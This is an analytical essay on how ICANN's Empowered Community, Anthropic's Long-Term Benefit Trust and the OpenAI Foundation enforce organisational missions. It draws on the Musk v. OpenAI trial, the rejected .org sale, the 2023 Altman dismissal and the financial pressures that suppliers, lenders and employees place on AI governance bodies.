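Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He helped found the nonprofit and gave it between $38 million and $44 million, depending on the account, then sued in 2024 over its turn towards profit. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, two claims went to trial: breach of charitable trust (an allegation that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (an allegation that the defendants had profited unfairly at his expense).

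A donor normally can't sue a charity over how it uses his gift, because the money now belongs to the charity. The attorney general usually brings such complaints. One way around this is for the donor to claim a charitable trust, arguing that he gave the money on terms that still bind whoever holds it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken it over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

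On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits* reports time limits of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that Musk had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

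The jury's finding that both claims were untimely was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him.

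Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The judge suggested that the appeal might be hard to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

Time limits are a particular problem when an organisation drifts from its mission in small steps. A donor who sues after the first step can show little harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the pattern to become clear. California's attorney general has more time, generally ten years, to enforce a charitable trust.

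Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, because he owned a competing AI company. But his case produced useful evidence that no attorney general had published, namely trial testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested delays.

### Inside knowledge and independence

The people who know an organisation best are often the least willing to sue it. ICANN's stakeholders follow its work closely, but some earn their living from the domain name system and need ICANN's cooperation. Anthropic's managers and large investors know the company well, but they gain from the growth that the trustees may need to restrain. The OpenAI Foundation can see almost everything its company's board sees, mainly because the two boards share most of their members.

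A state official doesn't depend on the company for a job or a return on shares, but has to choose among many possible cases. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was still building a programme to hold AI companies to account while investigating Musk's company xAI over sexualised images. Nobody outside government can make him prioritise enforcing OpenAI's mission over other cases.

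States also have their own interests. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists a commitment to remain in California among the concessions Bonta secured from OpenAI, alongside protections for safety and charitable assets. An official who wants a large employer to stay may hesitate to seek a court order that would make it want to leave.

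ICANN's Empowered Community can enforce its powers in court, and the California attorney general also supervises ICANN because it is a nonprofit in that state. The attorney general's office intervened when ICANN was deciding on the sale of the .org registry. It can act even if the five bodies that make up the Community can't agree to. Anthropic's Trust has no alternative enforcer of this kind.

OpenAI's weakness is that its independent enforcers depend on others for information. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who serve only the Foundation, could help because they can follow the company's board discussions. If either suspected that managers were hiding an incident, he could tell the attorney general's office which documents to demand. The memorandum provides for meetings between that office and the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, but it doesn't require Kolter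 or Christiano to attend.

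## Who holds the powers and how they have used them

ICANN's Empowered Community uses its powers every year, but it has never overturned a board decision. It mostly confirms directors whom other bodies have nominated and lets the deadline for rejecting a budget pass. The table counts its main actions in 2019 and from 2021 to 2026, using ICANN's *Empowered Community Correspondence* (2026) and the equivalent lists for the earlier years.

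| Year | Board seats filled | Decisions open to rejection | Petitions by one of the five bodies | Rounds of Fundamental Bylaw approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026, to 3 December | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 28 | 2 | 4 |

The 38 appointments are poor evidence that the community is willing to use its powers, because it must appoint everyone the other bodies nominate. In 2026 it confirmed each nominee within ten days. It has more choice over changes to Fundamental Bylaws, which fail without its approval, but the letters show no objection in any of the four rounds. In an earlier round, in 2017, it approved a change that let the board create a committee to handle complaints.

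The ASO also tried to use its inspection right in December 2019, when it asked for records about the planned sale of the .org registry. ICANN refused, saying the right covers only accounts and board minutes (Domain Incite, *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*).

The 2026 budget cycle was typical. On 11 May ICANN's secretary gave notice of four decisions the community could reject. The Number Resource Organization's *Notice to the ASO Community on Approval Action Community Forum* (2026) lists them as a budget for the IANA functions, a budget for ICANN itself, a five-year plan and a Standard Bylaw amendment. None of the community's member bodies accepted a petition against either budget or the plan, and on 2 June the Empowered Community Administration certified that the time for doing so had run out.

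### Two petitions without a second supporter

The ALAC, which represents individual internet users, started both petitions in the table because ICANN has put off three periodic reviews that its Bylaws require. These reviews cover ICANN's accountability, its security work and its service for looking up who has registered a domain. The last accountability review report dates from May 2020.

In June 2025 the ALAC asked the other four bodies to join a request that the board reconsider its decision to postpone the next accountability review. According to Domain Incite, no body had started such a request since ICANN separated from the US government. None of the four supported the ALAC's request within the 21 days allowed, and the ccNSO objected (Murphy, 2025, *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*). In a letter to ICANN's board that August, the ALAC (2025) accepted the outcome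 but said it was worried about "the precedent being set".

The board then wrote the delay into the Bylaws with a 2026 amendment that allows ICANN to suspend the reviews for up to 24 months, with 90 more days before they restart. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), the ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, more than nine years after the last one. The ALAC objected that the board was changing its obligations only after failing to meet them. It also accused ICANN of neglecting the reviews in favour of a new round of top-level domains, which will bring in revenue.

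BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* describes how the other bodies responded. The ASO consulted the regional address registries' communities, received no comments in favour of the petition and declined to support it. The ccNSO's council held a special meeting and also declined. The GNSO's council scheduled an extraordinary vote for 7 June, but neither the GNSO nor the governments' committee had offered support by the deadline on 9 June. The challenge therefore ended before it reached a community forum, and the five bodies never discussed together whether ICANN should be able to suspend reviews of its own accountability.

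The ALAC complained that the other bodies had dismissed its 2025 petition "without explanation", although the ccNSO had published its reasons. The ccNSO shared the ALAC's concern about the delays but wanted to rethink the whole system of reviews before starting another review. Under the community's procedures, this disagreement about the remedy was enough to stop the challenge.

### Companies that ICANN regulates

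Registries run top-level domains such as .com, and registrars sell names in those domains to the public. Both work under contracts with ICANN, which sets rules for them and charges them fees. They also have seats in the GNSO, so companies that ICANN regulates help oversee it. In 2017, according to Domain Incite, the GNSO's representative on the Empowered Community Administration was James Bladel of GoDaddy, a large registrar, though the post gave him little personal power.

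The companies have more influence through the GNSO's council. The council has two houses, and registries and registrars fill almost all the seats in one of them. The GNSO Council's *Final Proposed Agenda 2026-06-07* (2026) shows that supporting the ALAC's petition required a simple majority in each house. The companies could therefore have blocked the GNSO's support even if everyone in the other house had voted for it. They also stood to gain from the new domains that the ALAC believed were distracting ICANN, but this is not evidence of how they voted.

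There is a good argument for including them. Their fees pay for most of ICANN's work, so they have a strong reason to look for waste in its budget. They have much less reason to complain if ICANN enforces its contracts too gently. Users might complain about that, but the ALAC can't reject anything without help from other bodies.

### Why the community so rarely objects

The community's powers may deter the board from making decisions the community would reject. Alternatively, the community's members may be satisfied with the board's decisions, or too busy and indifferent to challenge them. Any of these would produce the same long run of deadlines passing without a challenge. BTW Media notes that NTIA had hoped the community would rarely need its powers.

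The public consultations before each decision could help tell the explanations apart. If the powers deter the board, it should revise a draft after one of the five bodies objects, and more readily for budgets, which the community can reject, than for fees, which it can't. If members are satisfied, few serious objections should remain when the board votes. If they are indifferent, hardly anyone would answer the consultations, or the board would ignore objections and nobody would pursue them. BTW Media suggests that ICANN publish the changes it makes in response to each body's concerns, and that the five bodies report every petition they receive, including those they turn down.

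The 2026 decisions provide some evidence of this kind. No one opposed the amendments to Articles 17 and 18, so members were probably satisfied with them. The ALAC had criticised the amendment on reviews during the consultation, but the board adopted it with few of the changes the ALAC wanted. The prospect of a petition from one body evidently did not deter the board. The ASO's consultation drew no support for the petition, which could reflect satisfaction or indifference.

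The two failures may also weaken any deterrence in future, because the board has now seen a body with a detailed complaint fail twice to find an ally. The board would still have reason to fear a dispute that angered several bodies at once, such as an attempt to take away their powers. Avri Doria, a participant in ICANN's work on reviews, told the June 2026 forum that she had been part of "several unsuccessful appeals" to the community but was still glad the mechanisms existed (ICANN).

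### Anthropic's changing group of trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a shorter record, and most of the public part consists of appointments.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names the first five trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zach Robinson |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves to join the US government's AI Safety Institute |
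| May 2024 | The Trust elects its first director, Jay Kreps, a software executive |
| May 2025 | The Trust elects Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, becomes a trustee |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, becomes a trustee |
| February 2026 | The Trust elects Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft |
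| April 2026 | The Trust elects Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, becomes a trustee |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, becomes a trustee |

Bahl and Robinson had also left by the time Bernanke joined, so only Shah remains from the original five. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, giving the Trust four trustees (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

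The Trust was slow to fill both its own seats and the board seats it was entitled to fill. It had only three trustees from April 2024 until June 2025. Going by the timetable quoted on LessWrong, it elected Hastings ten months after it gained the right to a second director, and Liddell fifteen months after it gained the right to a third. Good directors are hard to find, and a bad choice could have done more harm than a vacancy, but the Trust had less influence over the board's decisions while the seats were empty.

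The delay may have mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause work on dangerous models. By then the Trust had elected three directors, one short of a majority. Under Anthropic's policy on such models, the board approved changes in consultation with the Trust, but the trustees had no veto, so the board could have made this change against their advice. The trustees could also have supported it, since a trustee might sincerely believe that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead.

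Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is also a poor test of the trustees' willingness to use their powers. The company gave the model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The trustees may well have favoured this caution, but so did Anthropic's managers. Testing that willingness would require a case in which the trustees pressed for a restriction that managers opposed.

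The trustees have some of the independence Anthropic promised. According to Anthropic, they have no financial stake in the company and are paid only for their time and service. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and the others also made their careers elsewhere. They don't depend on their places on the Trust, which makes it easier to disagree with the company. But none of the four made a career in AI research, so they have to rely on others to explain what a new model can do.

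Cuéllar's move from overseeing Anthropic to working for it as chief global affairs officer shows a gap in the rule against owning shares. A trustee who hoped for a senior post at the company would have a reason not to offend its managers, even without owning shares. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would reduce the temptation.

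Some trustees also help with the work of the company they oversee. Anthropic said Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. This work should teach him more about the company than formal briefings would, but it could also make him more sympathetic to the people he oversees.

### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation's directors are much closer to the company they control. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the eleven also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined both boards in July 2026. The other two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board.

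Kolter, who teaches computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, has the more powerful position because he chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for appointing a second Foundation-only director. The report card suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment for publicity, during an outcry over safety. He was nonetheless unusually well qualified, having held a similar role at a competitor as one of Anthropic's first trustees.

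OpenAI can defend the overlap between its two boards on the grounds that it has done what it agreed to do. The attorneys general of California and Delaware knew that most directors would serve on both boards and required only two who did not. Shared directors also learn of the company's plans early and can act on them as company directors, without waiting for the Foundation to intervene. A separate board might be more independent but know much less about the company.

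That defence works best when the charity and the company have the same interests. When their interests differ, the overlap becomes what the *OpenAI Report Card* calls a structural conflict of interest.

The report card also describes directors' outside interests that came to light in Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the 2025 agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held equity. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The report card calls the pattern self-dealing. These interests alone don't prove that OpenAI got a bad bargain or that the directors influenced the deals, but they give them another reason to care about OpenAI's commercial choices.

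The OpenAI Foundation is the only one of the three bodies with a documented record of delaying a product, through the two requests that Kolter described in court. The committee is not known to have ordered a halt over management's objection.

The committee's ability to judge a model also depends on OpenAI's staff. According to the report card, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have moved some of that work elsewhere in the company. If it did not, the committee now has fewer specialists to warn it that a release should be delayed.

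### Whom the holders depend on

The three bodies differ in how they choose their members, but each relies on the organisation it oversees for much of its practical support.

| | Empowered Community | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the holders | Each of the five bodies, under its own rules | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The existing directors |
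| Financial interests | Some members earn their living from domain names | Payment for their time, but no equity or profits | The Foundation owns shares, and some directors have stakes in OpenAI's business partners |
| Who supplies staff and resources | ICANN | Anthropic, when the request is reasonable | OpenAI Group, free of charge |
| Main source of information | Public consultations, accounts and minutes | Requests to Anthropic and advice to its leaders | Seats on the company's board and Kolter's access to its papers |
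| Whom the holders answer to | The members of their own body | Mainly one another | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

ICANN's own employees handle the Empowered Community's paperwork. In June 2026, ICANN employee Christian Wheeler circulated a draft of the notice that ended the ALAC's petition (Wheeler (2026), in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*). An employee could do this clerical task fairly, but in a serious dispute with ICANN, the community would need advice from people who don't work for ICANN. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee would have the same problem if they wanted a second opinion on a dangerous model, and they would need the advice much sooner.

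ICANN's bodies are also easier for outsiders to judge. ICANN publishes the community's petitions and formal notices, usually within a few days, so community members can see whether their representatives acted. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee publish nothing comparable.

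## What happened when large sums stood on the other side

Most of the decisions that ICANN's community lets pass each year have little financial effect on anyone. Three disputes involved far larger sums. A private equity firm tried to buy the registry behind .org, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive shortly before a large share sale, and OpenAI later tried to free its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. Anthropic's Trust has not yet faced a public conflict of this kind.

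### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit, runs .org, the domain that many charities and other noncommercial groups use. Its parent, the Internet Society, is also a charity. On 13 November 2019, PIR announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a newly formed private equity firm. Domain Incite put the price at $1.135 billion.

According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), PIR would have become a for-profit company with $360 million in debt, nearly four times its yearly revenue. The Internet Society, which received about $48 million from PIR in 2018, would have gained a $1 billion endowment.

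The sale needed ICANN's written consent because PIR's contract with ICANN required it for any change of control. The contract also barred ICANN from withholding consent unreasonably. PIR argued that ICANN could not review PIR's conversion to a for-profit company (Digital Watch's *PIR asks ICANN to review.org sale until end of February*).

The Empowered Community had no vote on the matter. Its nine powers concern how ICANN governs itself, while consent to a registry's new owner is a contractual decision left to the board. The community can block ICANN from selling its own main assets, but in this case the Internet Society was the seller.

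Domain Incite found four powers the community might have used indirectly: removing individual directors, recalling the board, asking for reconsideration or an independent review, and going to court. An independent review looked the most promising, because ICANN had lost such cases fairly regularly and a long one might have delayed the sale for a year or more.

The ASO made its inspection request to find out whether the community needed to act. On the ASO's behalf, Robles-Garay (2019), in *EC Decisional Participant Inspection Request re records pertaining to .org decision process*, asked ICANN for records of how ICANN would consider the sale and consult the public. The ASO seldom takes part in disputes about domain names, but it thought this one affected trust in ICANN as a whole.

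ICANN's general counsel refused the ASO's request on 4 February 2020, because the inspection right covers only accounts and minutes, which contained nothing about the sale. He invited the ASO to submit a narrower request. The ASO could also have appealed to ICANN's ombudsman or board, or asked the other bodies to join a case. Stephen Deerhake, who represented the ccNSO on the Empowered Community Administration, thought the ASO was unlikely to do so. In an archived ICANN mailing list message, he warned the ccNSO's council that "we are not prepared to deal with a Community IRP", meaning an independent review brought by the community.

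The request therefore produced no documents. Domain Incite points out that anybody can ask for a wider range of records under ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy. So a legal right meant to strengthen the community let the ASO request less than a member of the public could. One participant complained on another list, archived by ICANN (2020), that the community had spent years replacing American supervision only to learn that only a US court could force ICANN to disclose anything.

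California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more success. ICANN is a California charity, and on 23 January his office sent it a subpoena with 35 questions about the sale and about ICANN's earlier decision to remove price limits on .org names. He claimed the power to fine ICANN or revoke its corporate registration, according to Domain Incite.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2019 | PIR asks ICANN to approve the change of control |
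| 9 December | ICANN asks PIR for more information |
| 27 December | The ASO asks to inspect ICANN's records |
| 23 January 2020 | The attorney general sends ICANN his questions |
| 4 February | ICANN refuses the ASO's request |
| March | ICANN's board holds a public forum on the sale |
| 15 April | The attorney general urges ICANN to reject the sale |
| 16 April | ICANN and PIR extend the deadline to 4 May |
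| 30 April | ICANN's board refuses consent |

Becerra (2020), in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, told ICANN that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He objected that the new company would have to pay taxes and repay a large loan within five years, but Ethos had not identified the new services that would fund this. He warned that PIR might have to cut its operations if the business plan failed, and that organisations such as the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders depend on .org in a crisis. He promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and nonprofits.

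The letter reached ICANN a day before its board was due to discuss the sale (Murphy, 2020, *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate*). The board put off its decision and refused consent two weeks later. It described the letter as one consideration that "does not alone determine or require this outcome".

There is good evidence that the board had its own doubts. ICANN began asking PIR for more information in December, before the attorney general became involved, and its staff briefed the board about 30 times. The directors worried about the debt and how soon Ethos might sell. They also doubted a proposed Stewardship Council meant to protect .org's users, because PIR's board would approve its members. ICANN had received more than 30 letters, and Becerra cited one signed by 824 nonprofits.

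But the letter also changed the legal risks. Until then, the obvious danger was that Ethos would sue ICANN for unreasonably withholding consent. Now ICANN's own regulator might also take it to court if it agreed. Domain Name Wire wrote that Becerra, unlike the deal's other opponents, "has teeth". His letter also gave ICANN something to use in its defence if Ethos sued, and the board cited it as evidence that its refusal was reasonable. The letter probably made an already doubtful board more willing to refuse, though nobody can know whether it would have refused anyway.

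Ethos said that the decision "sets a dangerous precedent", according to *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020). Apart from a lawsuit, it had little to threaten ICANN with. The purchase price would have gone to the Internet Society, so ICANN's directors gave up none of that money themselves by rejecting the sale.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could overrule it. On 16 November four directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman: Ilya Sutskever (also OpenAI's chief scientist), Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The table draws on Fortune (2023), *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) and later testimony.

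| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board announces Altman's dismissal and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive |
| Saturday 18 November | Microsoft's lawyers prepare the papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff |
| Sunday 19 November | The board says it stands by its decision and chooses Emmett Shear, an outsider, to replace Murati. That night Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
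| Monday 20 November | Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to leave unless the directors resign. Sutskever signs their letter |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late in the evening, the board agrees to bring Altman back |

#### The employees

OpenAI had more than 700 employees, and over 750 names eventually appeared on the letter. The board could choose a new chief executive but could not make anyone work for him. The company's value lay mainly in what its researchers knew, so it would have been worth very little without them.

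Murati signed first. She had given Sutskever much of the material for a 52-page memo to the board about Altman's conduct, and the board had counted on her to lead the company after it removed him. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati was the one executive who knew the reasons for the decision and had the staff's confidence, so fewer people might have signed if she had defended it.

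#### The share sale

Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from OpenAI's staff and other holders at a valuation of $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages when the board fired Altman. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall, according to a report from The Information quoted by The Loadstar.

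The sale was set to go ahead again once Altman returned. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. If current employees had sold all of that, the total would have been about $1.3 million per signatory of the letter, though some of the sellers were former staff or investors.

The employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but that doesn't prove it was why they signed the letter. Many were loyal to him, and the signatories complained in the letter about how the board had removed him. A director that weekend could not have separated these motives, all of which favoured his return.

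#### Microsoft

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not known about the dismissal in advance. He could, however, offer jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threat to leave together much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Hundreds of people would otherwise have had to find new jobs separately, and some would have returned. The offer let them move together to a company that already had the computers and rights to OpenAI's technology. If they had, the directors would have lost their influence over the work as well as most of their staff.

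Nadella said employees were already planning to leave and he did not want competitors to recruit them. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). That is plausible, since Microsoft would have lost a great deal if the researchers had scattered, but his reasons did not change the effect on the board.

Microsoft also had some influence over who joined the new board. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024. The outgoing directors formally made the first appointments, as OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, pointed out at the trial. But Rosie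 Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

#### The board's silence

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no details. On Sunday it added that his lack of transparency had kept it from supervising the company properly. Fortune wrote on 21 November that the public still did not know why the board had fired him. Nadella said he couldn't get a clear answer from the directors either, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

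A much fuller account emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior executives had brought to the board. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Newsday). Sutskever had been thinking about the problem for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed the dispute on "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

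If employees had heard even part of this in November 2023, some might have hesitated before signing, because they would have known that senior colleagues shared the board's concerns. Instead they had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not explain themselves. Still, a pattern of behaviour is hard to prove over a weekend, and a better explanation would not have saved the share sale or made Microsoft withdraw its offer.

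#### What made the board give way

The threat of mass resignation was the immediate cause, but it may not have been enough alone. On Sunday night Altman texted Murati to ask whether to send the board the employees' letter, and she replied that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She was not a neutral observer by then, but if she was right, Toner's testimony about Microsoft matters more. A board might accept its company's collapse to stop dangerous work, but see no point in it if the same work would move to a company it didn't control.

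The share sale gave employees another reason to act quickly, and because the board stayed silent, nobody argued its side to them. The directors had planned the dismissal carefully enough to keep it secret, but they seem to have planned much less for the following days, when they needed cooperation from nearly everyone the decision had surprised.

### OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control

The nonprofit kept legal control of OpenAI when Altman returned, but OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended it. Fortune (2025) described nonprofit control as a structure that OpenAI "is trying to shed but still has".

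The old arrangement also limited what investors could earn. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about the terms agreed with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to give every investor its target return. Of that, $92 billion would have gone to Microsoft and $6.08 billion, or about 2%, to the nonprofit. From 2025 investors' targets were to rise by 20% a year, which pushed back the nonprofit's claim on the remaining profits.

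This time the nonprofit's directors supported the plan, so somebody else had to defend the nonprofit's control.

In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's operating assets. *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) called the bid hostile, and OpenAI turned it down. Musk owned a competing company, so the directors had reason to doubt that selling to him would serve the mission. But the offer put a public price on what the nonprofit was about to give up, so the attorneys general could ask OpenAI to explain why its charity should surrender control for much less.

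OpenAI abandoned the plan in early May and reached its final agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October. Their pressure is the most likely reason for the reversal, because they were the only critics who could have blocked the plan. The nonprofits and labour leaders who had petitioned California could only ask the officials to act. Musk could impose costs and delay, but OpenAI kept fighting his lawsuit after it changed the plan. Little is known about what the attorneys general told OpenAI in private. The 2026 trial might have revealed more, but Courthouse News reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disallowed most questions about their role, partly because the restructuring took place after Musk sued.

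Investors still got much of what they wanted, because the restructuring removed the caps on their returns. Nadella suggested that Microsoft might have expected more than its 27% if OpenAI had become a regular company. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's right to choose the directors, but not its claim on profits above the caps.

Whether the nonprofit got a fair price is disputed. Schizer testified that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed facts that Musk's lawyers had yet to prove. When OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth around $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford, Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

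The attorneys general were in a stronger position than OpenAI's board had been in 2023, because they only had to withhold their agreement and the company wanted the deal more urgently than they did. Becerra was in a similar position with the .org sale, which his questions alone delayed by months. OpenAI's board needed hundreds of people to keep working under a new chief executive, so its position worsened every day without a settlement. Employees could not have put pressure on an attorney general, as they did on the board, by threatening to join Microsoft.

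### How far ICANN's experience transfers

ICANN's refusal to approve the sale of .org shows that a mission-bound organisation can reject a billion-dollar deal. But it is a poor guide to how an AI company would behave, because the money would have gone to somebody else. ICANN has no shareholders and its staff own no part of it, so directors who voted against the sale didn't reduce the savings of anyone there.

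Anthropic also handles far more money than ICANN. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. That is about $185 million a day, more than ICANN's ordinary budget of roughly $150 million for a whole year.

Anthropic's spending commitments are larger still, at about $895 billion in the same filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company must therefore keep growing to pay for them, and anyone who slows its growth for safety makes those payments harder to meet.

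ICANN also has no competitor. A registry that disliked the decision on .org could not take its domain to another organisation that managed the internet's root zone, whereas an AI company's customers and researchers can leave for a rival.

#### Suppliers

A supplier's influence begins with the contract. If an AI company has agreed to pay for a fixed amount of computing each month and its guardians delay a model, the company still owes the payments but does not receive the sales it expected. A long delay forces it to raise more money or ask the supplier for easier terms. The supplier can agree, refuse, or ask for something in return, such as more rights to the company's technology. Managers can see what the delay is costing even if nobody at the supplier mentions the guardians.

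Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI shows how much a supplier can get without a vote. Microsoft gained wider access to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to sell it, and the right to place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that about one in ten engineers there would be Microsoft employees. These rights also helped make his job offer in November 2023 believable, because Microsoft could have carried on with the technology.

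But a supplier can also depend on its customer. Nadella called Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI "a massive dependency", because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. A supplier in that position has reason to keep its customer in business, even when it dislikes what the customer's overseers do. Having several suppliers also weakens the influence of each, and OpenAI has since gained the right to offer its products through any cloud provider.

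#### Lenders

Lenders put pressure on a company through covenants, which are promises normally included in a loan agreement. The borrower might promise, for example, to keep a certain amount of cash or limit payments to its owners. If it breaks a covenant, the lender can usually demand early repayment or charge for a waiver, and the borrower's directors then have to consider the lender before any mission.

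This was part of the case against the sale of .org. Although PIR's lenders would have had no board seat and no vote on domain prices, PIR would have had to repay them, and the easiest ways to do so were to charge nonprofits more or spend less on running the registry. Ethos offered to limit price increases until June 2027. ICANN's board was still concerned that the debt would make PIR's finances less stable, since its income forecasts might prove wrong.

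An AI developer can face the same pressure on a larger scale. Rijo, reporting on the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement, put the interest on Broadcom's $42 billion of chip notes at 9%. A year's interest on the full sum would be about $3.8 billion, and it would be due even if the trustees thought a new model was not ready.

#### Employees with shares

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed how much pressure employees with shares can put on a board when they act together and another employer is willing to hire them all.

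A public listing changes when employees feel the financial effect of a guardian's decision. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were waiting for a single sale that the board's decision could wreck. At a listed company, the share price moves every day. If Anthropic's trustees forced a delay and the price fell by 5%, an employee with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 on paper that day. But staff who can sell on the open market depend less on any one deal, so a guardian's decision is less likely to threaten all their gains at once.

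Employees can also defend a mission by threatening to leave, but this has worked less well. Campbell left OpenAI after it told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. Members of the disbanded teams could look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her continue. The threat of more than 750 departures had restored a chief executive in less than a week, but her departure did not bring the team back.
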